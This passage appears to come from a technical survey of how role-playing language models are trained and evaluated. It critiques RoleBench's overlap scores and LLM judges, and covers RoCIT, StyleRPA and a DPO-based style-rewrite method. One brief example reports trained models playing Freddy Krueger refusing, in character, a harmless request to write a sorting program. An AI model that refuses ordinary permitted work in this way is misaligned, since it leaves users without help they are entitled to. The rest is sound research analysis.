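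That is a fair argument, but it limits what we can conclude from SPE. A high score on this split means that the model can repeat facts from its training when the question is worded a little differently. It does not mean that the model can answer questions about the character's story in general. Comparing such a model with one that never saw the training data gives the trained model an unfair advantage.

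The notes may also be wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote the only reference answer to each of these questions, and no later step checked it against the script. If GPT-3.5 invented a detail about Moriarty, a model that learned the invention could score higher than one that gave the true answer. GPT-4 is at a further disadvantage because it may know the answer but word it differently from GPT-3.5.

The role generalisation split avoids the problem of repeated questions because the model has not trained on these characters. But a low SPE score on this split is weak evidence against the training method, because the method could hardly have taught the model facts about characters missing from the data.

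### What the LLM judge looks for

Wang and colleagues also used GPT models as judges, with a prompt adapted from AlpacaEval, a tool for comparing general assistants. In the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 judged the English replies and GPT-4 the main Chinese comparison. The judge compared each model's replies with RoleGPT's, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked its reply. To save money, the team used only 20 general and 20 role-specific questions per character for the first split, and 50 of each for the second.

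The judge receives the character's name, description and catchphrases, the question and the competing replies. It has to rank the replies and give a reason for each rank. The prompt includes warnings against favouring a reply because of its position or the model's name, and sets two criteria:

- The speaking style should be pronounced and fit the description, with the rule "The more distinctive the speaking style, the better."
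- The reply should contain knowledge and memories related to the character, "the richer, the better". If there is a reference answer, the judge should go by that.

Both criteria favor replies with more distinctive speech and more knowledge of the character. But real characters are not equally distinctive in every line, and good screenwriters know when to hold back. When Holmes takes the thug's cigar in the script, he says only that it is a good one and asks who the man works for. A rival reply that began "Elementary, my dear Watson! My keen eye for detail reveals a cigar of the finest quality", and then mentioned Moriarty and Scotland Yard, should win on both criteria, even though it would be a caricature.

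The judge's prompt contains no dialogue from the script. Apart from what the judge learned in training, its only information about how Holmes speaks is GPT-4's description, which includes a doubtful catchphrase. A reply that repeats the catchphrase will therefore seem to fit very well.

Requiring replies to fit the character's description limits exaggeration somewhat. A Lecter who shouted and swore would be distinctive but out of character, and a good judge would presumably mark the reply down. The prompt also briefly mentions text quality and tells the judge to rank the replies as most people would. But neither of the numbered criteria covers whether the answer to a general question is correct or whether the style suits the situation, so a Sparrow reply that gets the order of the weights wrong could still win for sounding like him.

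A judge's reliability also depends on the model used, which a later section covers. The prompt is a problem with any model, because a judge that followed it exactly would rank the more theatrical reply higher.

### When overlap and win rate disagree

Newer models offer a check on both kinds of score. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran the English part of the RoleLLM test on four open models, once with no system prompt and once with the character's description and instructions to play the part. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each reply with GPT-4's stored reference.

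| Model | Rouge-L, no prompt | Rouge-L, character prompt | Win rate, no prompt | Win rate, character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.6 | 13.9 | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 41.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 | 12.8 | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.4 | 11.0 | 38.8% | 94.5% |

Telling a model which character to play should improve its imitation, and the win rate rose for all four models. Rouge-L barely changed for one of them and fell for two. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate more than doubled while Rouge-L fell by about a tenth. Rouge-L doesn't reliably show whether a model has been given a role, so it is not much use for comparing the role-playing of models like these.

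Dong and colleagues explain that a good in-character reply can use quite different words from the reference. They suggest that Rouge-L may have been adequate when models struggled to produce relevant replies. This seems plausible, because a weak model that repeats the question or goes off topic will have little overlap with any reference. Rouge-L can therefore separate it from a competent model, but is much less helpful for choosing between two competent ones.

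Length may also explain why all the Rouge-L scores are so low. The average reply in RoleBench has about 30 words. A 150-word reply that contains every word of a 30-word reference in the right order gets an F1 of only 0.33.

Without a prompt telling it to play a character, Llama-3.1-8B beat GPT-4's in-character reference in 60% of comparisons. Some of the questions address the character by name, which would have given it a hint, but a model that mostly answers as itself still should not beat one in character on a role-playing test. One possible reason is the richness criterion, which could favour a long, informative reply whether or not it has the right voice.

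Qwen3-4B's 94.5% win rate is similarly hard to interpret. The model may be better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 at playing these characters, or it may just be better at the exaggeration that the judge's instructions encourage.

Researchers still use overlap. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) covers six role-playing benchmarks and scores RoleBench with Rouge. *RoleCDE* (2026) describes a method for training models to make decisions that fit their roles, and uses Rouge on both RoleBench splits to check that the training did not harm ordinary role-playing. It includes two simpler versions of Rouge, which count shared words and shared pairs of adjacent words. The scores stayed about the same, which *RoleCDE* treats as a sign that fidelity did not suffer. That inference is weak, because the results from Dong and colleagues show that large changes in how a model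 plays a character can leave Rouge-L almost unchanged.

### The case for the design

The main attraction of RoleBench is that a program can compute Rouge-L for all of a model's replies quickly and at almost no cost. Testing one model on the first English split takes up to 28,500 general replies, 300 for each of 95 characters, which is too many for people to read for every new model. Lin faced the same difficulty in 2004, when a large evaluation of summaries by hand would have taken over 3,000 hours.

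Rouge-L scores are also repeatable, because the same reply and references always produce the same score. An LLM judge may score the same reply differently a second time, or its owner may retire it. The public copy of the RoleLLM data includes RoleGPT's replies, so nobody has to pay for GPT-4 to repeat the comparison.

Using separate scores was also a good decision, though each has flaws. A single role-playing score would hide the difference between a model that talks like Sparrow but can't sort four weights and one that sorts them but sounds like a textbook. CUS and RAW at least give a researcher a reason to read the replies and find out which it is. For models as weak as the small open ones of 2023, many of which were poor at both imitating a character and answering correctly, the scores probably did show large differences.

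Wang and colleagues also had three graduate students in natural language processing evaluate replies to a random subset of 500 questions in each language, the same subset the team had used for Character.AI. The students followed the same method as the GPT judges, which makes their evaluation a useful check on whether GPT ranks replies as people would under the same rules. It doesn't test the rules themselves, since students who look for the most distinctive style will also tend to reward caricature. The students also had to know a great many characters, including Coriolanus and the tow truck in *Cars*.

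Each RoleBench test item is a single question with a single reply, so no score covers a whole conversation. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the trained model's Jack Sparrow says goodbye with "Why is the rum always gone?" The line works well as a farewell, but a user would quickly tire of it if he ended every reply that way. A judge that saw the replies one at a time could still give each one full marks.

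## Does training on this data give an open model the character's voice?

Wang and colleagues trained two small open models on RoleBench, one for each language. RoleLLaMA is LLaMA-7B trained on the English data, and RoleGLM is ChatGLM2-6B, a chat model for Chinese and English, trained on the Chinese data. After training, both played characters much more like GPT-4 does, but it is harder to tell whether they also became more like the characters themselves. Both models date from 2023, so their scores are outdated, though later teams still use the method as a baseline.

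### How RoCIT works

The training method is role-conditioned instruction tuning, or RoCIT. Each example has three labelled parts: an instruction, an input and a response. The instruction contains the character's name, description and catchphrases, plus the role-playing rules that RoleGPT received. The input is the user's question, and the response is the stored reply from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues took this layout from Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA-7B on general instructions.

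The model receives all three parts but learns only from predicting the response. In the notation used earlier for ChatHaruhi, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid s_R, q, a_{<t}, \Theta)$$

Here $a_t$ is the next word fragment of the stored reply, $a_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, $s_R$ is the instruction for the character and $q$ is the question. Suppose LLaMA-7B assigns a probability of 1% to "Three" as the first word of Lecter's answer about the fruit. That word adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds only 0.7. The instruction and the question affect these probabilities, but the loss is computed only on the reply.

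LoRA keeps the number of trained weights small. Where the original model multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, the trained model computes

$$W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is 8 and the scaling factor $\alpha$ is 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in LLaMA-7B, $A$ and $B$ together have about 65,000 weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$.

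All 95 English characters share these matrices, whereas Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each figure. Only the instruction determines which character RoleLLaMA plays. A user can therefore switch from Lecter to Sparrow by changing a paragraph in the instruction, or write a paragraph for a new character.

If a character's name always comes with the same description in training, the model can learn to recognise the name "Hannibal Lecter" and ignore the description. It would still do well on Lecter, so only a test on characters it wasn't trained on can show whether it has learned to play someone from a description.

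### New questions for familiar characters

These are the results for English characters on questions held out of training. The win rates are against RoleGPT.

| Model | CUS | RAW | SPE | Win rate, GPT-4 judge | Win rate, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGPT | 57.6 | 53.2 | 32.3 | – | – |
| Character.AI | 41.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.2 | 35.3 | 27.0 | 16.0% | 20.0% |
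| Vicuna-13B | 21.0 | 25.5 | 29.1 | 32.0% | 23.4% |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% |

Character.AI's scores and all the human judgements come from a subset of 500 questions.

Alpaca is the most useful comparison because it is the same LLaMA-7B with general training instead of role-play training. The original LLaMA-7B has a CUS of only 12.9, but it had never learned to follow instructions. General training alone produces more than half of the rise from 12.9 to 32.9. The remaining nine points or so are a fairer estimate of what RoleBench added, with no loss in RAW.

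RoleLLaMA has a higher SPE score than RoleGPT, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to Context-Instruct. Many of the SPE test questions are near-duplicates of training questions (see the previous section), so the higher score is unsurprising.

RoleLLaMA is 25 points behind RoleGPT on the CUS overlap score, yet both kinds of judge preferred its replies slightly more than half the time. Part of the CUS gap exists only because GPT-4 wrote both RoleGPT's replies and the references. The judged questions also favour RoleLLaMA, since half of the questions GPT-4 judged were about the character's life, and RoleLLaMA had been trained on similar ones. A single win rate for both halves could hide a clear lead on those questions and a clear deficit on the general ones.

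The human judges' 52% result is effectively a tie, because the margin of error on 500 questions is about four points. GPT-4 judged up to 3,800 questions, so its preference for RoleLLaMA is less likely to be due to chance. Even a tie was impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, provided the judges were rewarding the right qualities.

Character.AI beats RoleLLaMA by nine points on CUS but wins far fewer comparisons. Its printed replies are mostly plain, complete sentences, which may share words with a reference without sounding like anyone in particular. Its CUS score of 41.9 may also be unreliable. *HyCoRA* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Rouge-L of only 28.2 for Character.AI on RoleBench's general English questions, against 37.1 for a LLaMA-2-7B trained in RoleLLM's way. Character.AI could have changed its model in the meantime, and nobody can rerun the original test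 on the 2023 version.

On the five Chinese characters, RoleGLM averages 45.7, just above RoleGPT's 45.3. It scores 50.5 on CUS, 52.6 on RAW and 34.1 on SPE, but beats RoleGPT only on SPE. The students preferred RoleGLM to RoleGPT 52.4% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 36.4% of the time. With only five characters and a 16-point gap between the judges, the claim that RoleGLM matches GPT-4 is weakly supported.

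### Jack Sparrow and the weights

Wang and colleagues also print sample replies, which are more revealing than the averages. In one, RoleLLaMA answers the question about the four weights as Jack Sparrow. The weights are in order from heaviest to lightest. He starts with yes, worries about "the poor little 7-kerel weight", and then adds "So, nope, none heavier nor lighter than each other." He ends by saying the weights are in proper pirate sequence.

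Wang and colleagues describe this answer as correct. Its opening is correct, but the later sentence is false, and the question required a simple yes or no. They also say the answer shows knowledge of the character, although it contains pirate talk and nothing about Sparrow's life.

The question is faulty because its explanation of "No", that at least one weight is lighter than an earlier one, is true of any list sorted from heaviest to lightest. Wang and colleagues count Alpaca's answer of "No" as a mistake, although Alpaca followed this explanation and gave the same reason.

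RoleLLaMA's reply imitates Sparrow's voice well and is livelier than RoleGPT's, but the model had learned to sound like Sparrow without learning to reason clearly. Its answer as Jack Torrance, the murderous caretaker in *The Shining*, has the same problem. Asked which ingredients of a spaghetti dish can be washed off, he claims that garlic has a stinger and settles on "maybe even half the peppercorns". Wang and colleagues praise the rude manner. The rambling suits Torrance, but a small model's ordinary confusion would look much the same.

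A short reply leaves less room for a voice. Models playing Imperial Concubine Hua, a haughty figure from a Chinese court drama, had to give the opposite of "The weather is nice today." RoleGPT used a literary phrase about heaven being unobliging. RoleGLM replied that the weather was absolutely terrible, which is more emphatic than the untrained ChatGLM2's "very bad" but still modern, everyday Chinese. Wang and colleagues credit both RoleGPT and RoleGLM with her arrogance, which seems generous to RoleGLM.

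### Ten characters the model had not trained on

These are the scores on the role generalisation split, which tests characters held out of training.

| Model | CUS | RAW | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleGPT | 60.2 | 53.2 | 29.9 |
| Alpaca-7B | 23.2 | 35.3 | 25.9 |
| RoleLLaMA-7B | 41.3 | 41.1 | 25.7 |

RoleLLaMA's gains in style carried over to new characters, where it scored 18 points higher than Alpaca on CUS. It only matched Alpaca on SPE, which is expected because the training data contained no knowledge of these characters' lives. Against RoleGPT, RoleLLaMA won 64.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and 56.1% of those judged by the students.

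RoleLLaMA's CUS of 41.3 for new characters isn't directly comparable with its 32.9 for familiar ones, because the two scores come from different tests. The characters and questions differ, and some references are easier to match. RoleGPT's CUS is also higher for new characters, by 2.6 points, and that of ChatPLUG, a Chinese dialogue model, is higher by 4.7, although neither was trained on any of RoleBench. Some of the same general questions may also have appeared in the training data, answered by other characters. If so, RoleLLaMA had already been trained on what the answers should contain and only had to change the voice.

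The high CUS may come from GPT-4's recurring habits, like opening with "Ah", rather than from the model reading descriptions well. One could test this by giving the model Lecter's description and comparing its replies with the references for Sparrow. If CUS barely fell, most of the gain would come from GPT-4's general manner of role-playing.

All six comparison models have the same RAW scores, to the decimal, in the test on new characters as in the test on familiar ones, so someone probably copied the column. The printed averages for three of these models also don't match their scores. If Alpaca's printed average of 30.2 is right, its RAW was about 41.5, slightly above RoleLLaMA's, so it is unclear whether RoleLLaMA was more accurate than Alpaca when playing new characters.

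The SPE score is uncertain too. A table in the paper's appendix lists RoleLLaMA's score on new characters as 35.0 instead of 25.7, and as 28.1 when it trained without the Context-Instruct data. If 35.0 is right, training on questions about characters such as Sherlock Holmes raised the score on questions about characters the model hadn't trained on. It can't have learned facts about the new characters that way, so it would have learned how GPT-3.5 tends to phrase such answers.

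### What each part of the data contributed

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of both models on only the general replies or only the role-specific ones.

| Training data | RoleLLaMA: CUS | RAW | SPE | RoleGLM: CUS | RAW | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 35.7 | 39.2 | 21.4 | 52.0 | 53.4 | 19.2 |
| Role-specific only | 25.1 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 46.9 | 34.8 |
| Both | 32.9 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 34.1 |

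The general data, which GPT-4 wrote in character, accounts for nearly all of RoleLLaMA's style score (CUS). Adding the role-specific data lowers that score by about three points, probably because GPT-3.5 wrote those answers in a flatter voice.

RoleLLaMA's SPE score, which is based on questions about the characters' lives, rises ten points when the model also trains on general questions, even though these have nothing to do with the characters. RoleGLM's score does not improve, probably because ChatGLM2 could already hold a conversation, whereas LLaMA-7B had to learn how to answer questions and the role-specific set was too small to teach it.

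Training on the general data alone gives RoleLLaMA an SPE of 21.4, below the original LLaMA's 25.5. This is probably because its answers became more theatrical and so shared fewer words with GPT-3.5's, not because it lost knowledge of the characters. SPE is meant to measure knowledge, but it is also sensitive to style.

The team then tested whether retrieved dialogue could replace the role-specific data. When a model was trained only on the general data, adding lines from the profile to the prompt lowered SPE from 21.4 to 19.1. For models trained on both kinds of data, a plain system instruction still scored higher than one with retrieved lines, with 38.1 versus 36.7 for RoleLLaMA and 34.1 versus 25.3 for RoleGLM. RoleGPT scored about the same either way.

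Wang and colleagues conclude that noisy dialogue distracts small models. That may be true, but they ran this comparison only on SPE. Lines from the film should make a reply sound more like the character and less like GPT-3.5's encyclopaedic prose, so we would expect SPE to fall even if the voice had improved.

Wang and colleagues compared RoleLLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. They also trained the 13-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, which scored 37.5 on CUS, 47.9 on RAW and 48.8 on SPE. It beat the 7-billion-parameter RoleLLaMA by about ten points each on RAW and SPE but by less than five on CUS. Size explains only part of this gain, because the LLaMA-2 model was also newer and already trained for chat.

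A model can evidently also lose a character's distinctive voice when most of its training data sounds like other people. When the team trained ChatGLM2 on all 95 English characters and the five Chinese ones, its Chinese CUS was 39.6, compared with 50.5 for RoleGLM and 39.4 for ChatGLM2 before this training. With only five English characters in the mix, the score was 47.6. Wang and colleagues explain that the Chinese characters use many expressions from older Chinese, which made up a much smaller share of the larger mix.

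### Training on the film's own lines

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and ChatGLM2 on the screenwriters' dialogue from the scripts, and both models did worse on the same test than they had without further training. The average of the three scores fell from 16.9 to 8.1 for LLaMA-7B and from 40.3 to 17.9 for ChatGLM2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the model's poor result to noise in the scripts. The scripts do contain noise, such as the thug's line left inside the narration in Holmes's profile. But this model couldn't have scored well even with perfect scripts, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the references. Holmes's line about the good cigar would score close to zero against almost any reference in RoleBench, even though lines like it are the only ones in the project that are certainly in his voice.

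The low RAW score, 5.1, does suggest that the model is a poor assistant. Characters in films rarely sort lists or name five French writers, so a model trained only on their conversations is unlikely to learn to finish such tasks. But the score doesn't measure how well the model learned the voice. To find out whether real dialogue teaches a voice less well than GPT-4's imitation does, the team would have needed judges who could see the film's lines, or a test on script lines held out of training. Later projects returned to authentic dialogue and got better results.

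### RoleBench in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train models in RoleLLM's way, mostly as a baseline for newer methods. Yang and colleagues did so with several base models on the Chinese data. Before this training, the newer chat models scored clearly higher on general questions, with a Rouge-L of 37.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 32.9 for ChatGLM2. Afterwards, all three models in the comparison scored between 50.2 and 50.6, just below GPT-4's 52.1, so starting from a better base model made no difference. This is probably because each model had learned GPT-4's wording about as fully as the random variation in GPT-4's replies allows, and Rouge-L can't measure anything beyond that.

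Yang and colleagues' own method aims to keep characters from blurring together. All characters share the matrix $B$, but each gets its own $A$, which a small extra network generates from the character's number. With ChatGLM2, this raised Rouge-L on general questions by only half a point, but the average win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 56%, against 36% for the shared version. As with the models that Dong and colleagues tested, the judge saw a clear difference where overlap scores barely changed. Because the method identifies a character by number and not by description, a user presumably can't add a new one just by writing a paragraph, as RoCIT allows.

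One of Yang and colleagues' examples shows how hard the old refusals are to remove. Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, is asked to write a program that checks alphabetical order. Both trained models refuse in character instead of writing it, and the ordinary LoRA version replies that it is there "to scare you, not to sort your fruit". Yang and colleagues prefer their own model's refusal because it has more catchphrases.

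For current models, it is doubtful that GPT-4's replies from 2023 are still worth learning from. Dong and colleagues were looking for a way to replace a long character prompt with a single trained token, and used RoleBench's character prompts as test material. In one version, the token learned from stored reference answers. In their own version, it learned mainly to reproduce what the same model says when it has the full prompt. The model's other weights stayed fixed in both. These are the win rates against GPT-4's stored replies:

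| Model | No prompt | Token trained on reference answers | Token trained on the model's own replies | Full character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7% | 31.6% | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 36.8% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4% | 46.7% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 65.5% | 92.9% | 94.5% |

Two of the four models did worse when they learned from the reference answers than when they had no prompt. The two kinds of token differ in other ways too, so the references may not be the only cause. But this judge now rates a small open model with an ordinary prompt above the reference answers in most comparisons, so such a model has little to gain from copying them.

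Newer role-play datasets have a similar problem. In *AdaMARP* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on existing sets such as Crab and CoSER generally lowered its quality on CharacterBench, a later role-playing benchmark. The outcome was different for a Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. For that model, *AdaMARP* recommends mixing in general instruction data, which fits what happened to LLaMA-7B in 2023. Much of RoleLLaMA's improvement came from learning things that current chat models have already learned before any role-play training.

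Studies with other aims, such as *Beware of Your Po!*, also use RoleBench. On new questions, *RoleCDE* reports Rouge-L scores of 23.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 19.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neither given further training. These scores seem to combine general and role-specific questions, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2023 results. If taken at face value, they would mean that these two chat models from 2024 are no better at role-playing than Alpaca.

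## How else can a character's style be labelled and taught?

RoleLLM taught small models to copy GPT-4's imitation of each character. Later researchers took evidence of a character's style from people's own quotations, counts of words and sentence types, dialogue in novels, and the model's existing knowledge. Some also let the model write its own replies and learn from scores.

### Quotations

*A Multi-Task Role-Playing Agent Capable of Imitating Character Linguistic Styles* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) introduces MRstyle, a Chinese dataset with three to ten quotations from each of 485 real people. They range from the philosopher Mencius to Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi.

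Another 947 people have no quotations in the dataset. The team matched each of them with a similar person who does, and inferred the style from that person's quotations. For the painter Zhang Daqian, for example, they used quotations from another painter, Qi Baishi. This can teach a model how a Chinese painter of the last century might talk, but not how Zhang's speech differed from Qi's.

The seven tasks are dialogue, dictionary definitions, essays, stories, product descriptions, comments on songs, and open questions. The stated total is 31,117 entries, but the task counts add up to 32,217.

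GPT-4o wrote the replies in two steps. When the team asked it to both do a task and imitate someone, its replies focused on the content and their style was generic. So the team first gave it a finished, ordinary answer and asked it to plan how the person might say something similar, such as where a quotation could fit into a story. They call this plan "posterior information" because it is made after an answer exists. GPT-4o then wrote the reply using both the quotations and the plan.

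In the paper's example, GPT-4o plays the ancient philosopher Laozi telling a fairy tale. Given only quotations, it wrote in modern Chinese about a little deer in a peaceful valley. Given the plan as well, it told the same story in terse classical Chinese, which suits Laozi much better. The team reports that a sample of other replies also improved, but gives no figures.

Many of the printed replies repeat the quotations. Asked to define an idiom for evasive speech, the model playing Lei Jun gives the meaning and then adds two of his slogans, one about speed being unbeatable and one about everyone enjoying technology. Anyone who knows Lei Jun would recognise him, but the slogan about speed has little to do with the idiom. The prompt for the trained model forbids copying quotations directly.

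Chen, Si and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on this data and called the result StyleRPA. They compared it with GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, which they also used as the judge. StyleRPA won 52.2% of comparisons on new questions. It was ahead on six of the seven tasks but won only 44.0% in dialogue. On ten people it had not trained on, it won 48.2%. The best of the older open models averaged about 12%.

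The comparison with GPT-4o was unfair because StyleRPA had the person's quotations in its prompt, GPT-4o had only biographical facts, and the judge ranked the replies partly by how well they fitted the quotations. In a smaller test on people with quotations, StyleRPA's win rate fell from 53.5% to 33.6% without them, so GPT-4o won about two thirds of the time when neither model saw quotations. The stronger finding is that a handful of authentic lines in the prompt raised StyleRPA's win rate by about 20 points. StyleRPA also generates an explanation of the person's style before its reply, and training without these explanations lowered the win rate by 12 points.

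### Measured features

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) measures a character's style and gives the model the measurements. The task is narrower than role-playing because the model only rewrites a neutral sentence in the character's voice, without changing its meaning. This makes it a purer test of speaking style than RoleBench.

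The study covers eight characters, including Sheldon Cooper and Sun Wukong, all speaking Chinese. To make the 8,272 training pairs, a language model worked backwards: it took lines in a character's voice and rewrote them as plain sentences.

Each character's description has three parts. One is a list of punctuation habits and keywords, with the keywords ranked by this formula:

$$\text{score}(w,t) = \bigl(1+\ln \text{count}_t(w)\bigr)\,\log_2\frac{P(w\mid t)}{P(w)}$$

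Here $\text{count}_t(w)$ is how often character $t$ uses the word $w$, $P(w\mid t)$ is the word's share of that character's text, and $P(w)$ is its share of the combined text. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high for words that the character uses more often than other characters do.

PMI alone can't distinguish words a character uses habitually from words used by chance. If a character's lines make up a fifth of the combined text, any word that only this character uses has a PMI of $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, whether it occurs once or fifty times. The first factor leaves the score at 2.3 for a single use but raises it to 11.4 for fifty.

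The formula picks out both habits of speech and topics, and treats them the same way. For Hu Tao, a mischievous undertaker in the video game *Genshin Impact*, it picks out "hehe" and similar giggles, which are habits of speech. For Zhongli, a dignified god from the same game, it picks out mostly things he talks about, such as "rock", "contract", "alchemy" and "Liyue", his country.

The second part consists of six syntactic measures. Zhu scales each one to a range from 0 to 1 across the training data.

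| Measure | Zhongli | Hu Tao | Li Yunlong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between grammatically linked words | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Verbs as a share of verbs and nouns | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Share of questions | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Share of commands | 0.27 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Share of sentence fragments | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Density of particles and interjections | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

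Li Yunlong, a blunt army officer in a Chinese war drama, asks the most questions and gives the most commands. These measures capture part of what RoleLLM calls dialogic fidelity, and they need little data. For one character, the values from 25 lines were very close to those from the whole corpus.

The third part is a set of 50 "pragmatic" labels for personality and tone, such as "kind", "sharp-tongued", "melancholy" and "tsundere", an anime term for someone who hides affection behind hostility. A small classifier assigns the labels, and the profile keeps the five most common. These labels look less reliable than the syntactic measures. Zhu calls the anime elf Frieren detached, but the labels from 25 of Frieren's lines include "energetic" and "submissive".

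### Preference training

Zhu first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to explain briefly how to restyle a sentence and then rewrite it. A larger model wrote the explanations used for training. After this stage, the small model sometimes gave a sensible explanation and then a sentence with little style in it.

To fix this, Zhu added preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss for one pair is

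$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to that change.

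To generate the rejected replies, Zhu removed the keyword list from the prompt and ran the fine-tuned model again, which gave accurate but bland sentences. But each reply starts with an explanation, so the model could lower the loss by favouring one explanation over another without improving the final sentence.

The solution was to put the chosen explanation, $e$, in front of both sentences. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of $\log \pi(e\mid x)$ for the explanation and $\log \pi(o\mid x,e)$ for the sentence $o$ that follows. With the same $e$ in both replies, the first term cancels out of the DPO loss, so the model can lower the loss only by changing the probabilities of the sentences. Zhu's main score was 0.610 after fine-tuning. Ordinary DPO left it unchanged, while DPO with shared explanations raised it to 0.632.

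### Zhongli's weekend

That main score is the Valid Style Score. It combines a style score, which measures how close a sentence is to the character's typical lines, with a semantic score, which measures how close it is in meaning to the neutral original. A separate classifier, trained to tell the eight characters apart, supplies the style score. If the semantic score is above 0.75, the style score counts in full, and otherwise the sentence gets zero:

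$$S_{\text{valid}} = S_{\text{style}} \times \mathbb{1}(S_{\text{semantic}} > 0.75)$$

Zhu compared the trained model with GLM-4.7, a far larger model given a prompt, and with the same 1.7B model after plain fine-tuning. DeepSeek V3.2 scored how well each model fitted the persona, and five people rated how natural the sentences sounded for the character. Both scores were out of five.

| System | Style | Semantic | Valid style | Persona (LLM judge) | Naturalness (people) |
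|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.958 | 0.614 | 0.194 | 4.918 | 3.02 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.580 | 0.883 | 0.537 | 3.799 | 2.60 |
| Structured training with DPO | 0.730 | 0.878 | 0.632 | 3.142 | 2.83 |

GLM-4.7's valid score is about a fifth of its style score, so probably only about one in five of its sentences kept enough of the meaning. For the trained model, the share is nearly nine in ten.

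In one neutral sentence, the speaker has no special plans for the weekend and will keep training to get stronger. GLM-4.7's Zhongli says instead that the power of rock needs no deliberate arrangement, and that he will study alchemy to strengthen his contract with Liyue. This version leaves out the weekend, and most of what it adds comes from the keyword list. The meaning would have changed less if the list had held more of Zhongli's habits of speech and fewer of his favourite subjects.

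GLM-4.7's result also reflects its prompt, which contained 25 typical words and instructions to "Use keywords" and keep the meaning. Because the prompt made using the words a requirement, the result is weak evidence that GLM-4.7 couldn't do better if told to use them only where they fit.

The trained model's Zhongli says he has no particular plans and is "merely" continuing his training, "that's all". Zhu considers this a good minimal rewrite for a restrained character. It is better than the alchemy, but few readers would guess who is speaking. Two of the model's sample sentences for Frieren use the same construction, roughly "just … nothing more", and Zhu treats it there as a mark of her style. The construction is on Frieren's keyword list but not among the words printed for Zhongli, so it may simply be a habit of the trained model, like GPT-4's "Ah".

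The Valid Style Score does little to discourage such caution, since a sentence that hardly changes will always pass the semantic test. The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.60 raises GLM-4.7's valid score from 0.194 to 0.554, though the trained model still leads with 0.714. Zhu acknowledges that the trained model may also have an advantage because the style classifier learned from the same sentences.

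The LLM judge reversed the ranking and put GLM-4.7 far ahead on persona. One test sentence was a question about whether an earthquake had frightened anyone. GLM-4.7, playing a character who meows, added a meow, a star emoticon and an invitation to come and chat. The judge gave this version full marks for persona, relevance and preserving the intent.

Human raters saw much less difference. GLM-4.7 was slightly ahead on naturalness, even though the question included a warning about keyword stacking, and slightly behind on whether raters would want to use the reply (2.81 against 2.93). Both results are best treated as ties, because the gaps are small and the raters agreed only moderately. The trained model was clearly better on faithfulness to the meaning, scoring 4.41 against 3.24. No system scored much above 3 for naturalness.

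Zhu also removed each part of the description in turn. The Valid Style Score fell by 0.069 when the keywords and punctuation were removed, and by about 0.025 when either the labels or the syntactic measures were removed. This doesn't prove that vocabulary matters most to a listener, because the rejected replies in the preference training were written without keywords, so that stage trained the model to use them.

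Numbers can also describe a character's personality instead of their wording. *PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives each character 26 scores for traits, values and ways of handling conflict, and trains a model on dialogue from 539 novels. A score for extraversion might help a model predict whether Holmes would welcome a visitor, but it is little help in choosing his words.

### Dialogue from novels

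When RoleLLM's researchers trained models on film scripts, the scores fell, but the test compared the models' replies with text written by GPT models. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to authentic dialogue and used the original scenes in its test.

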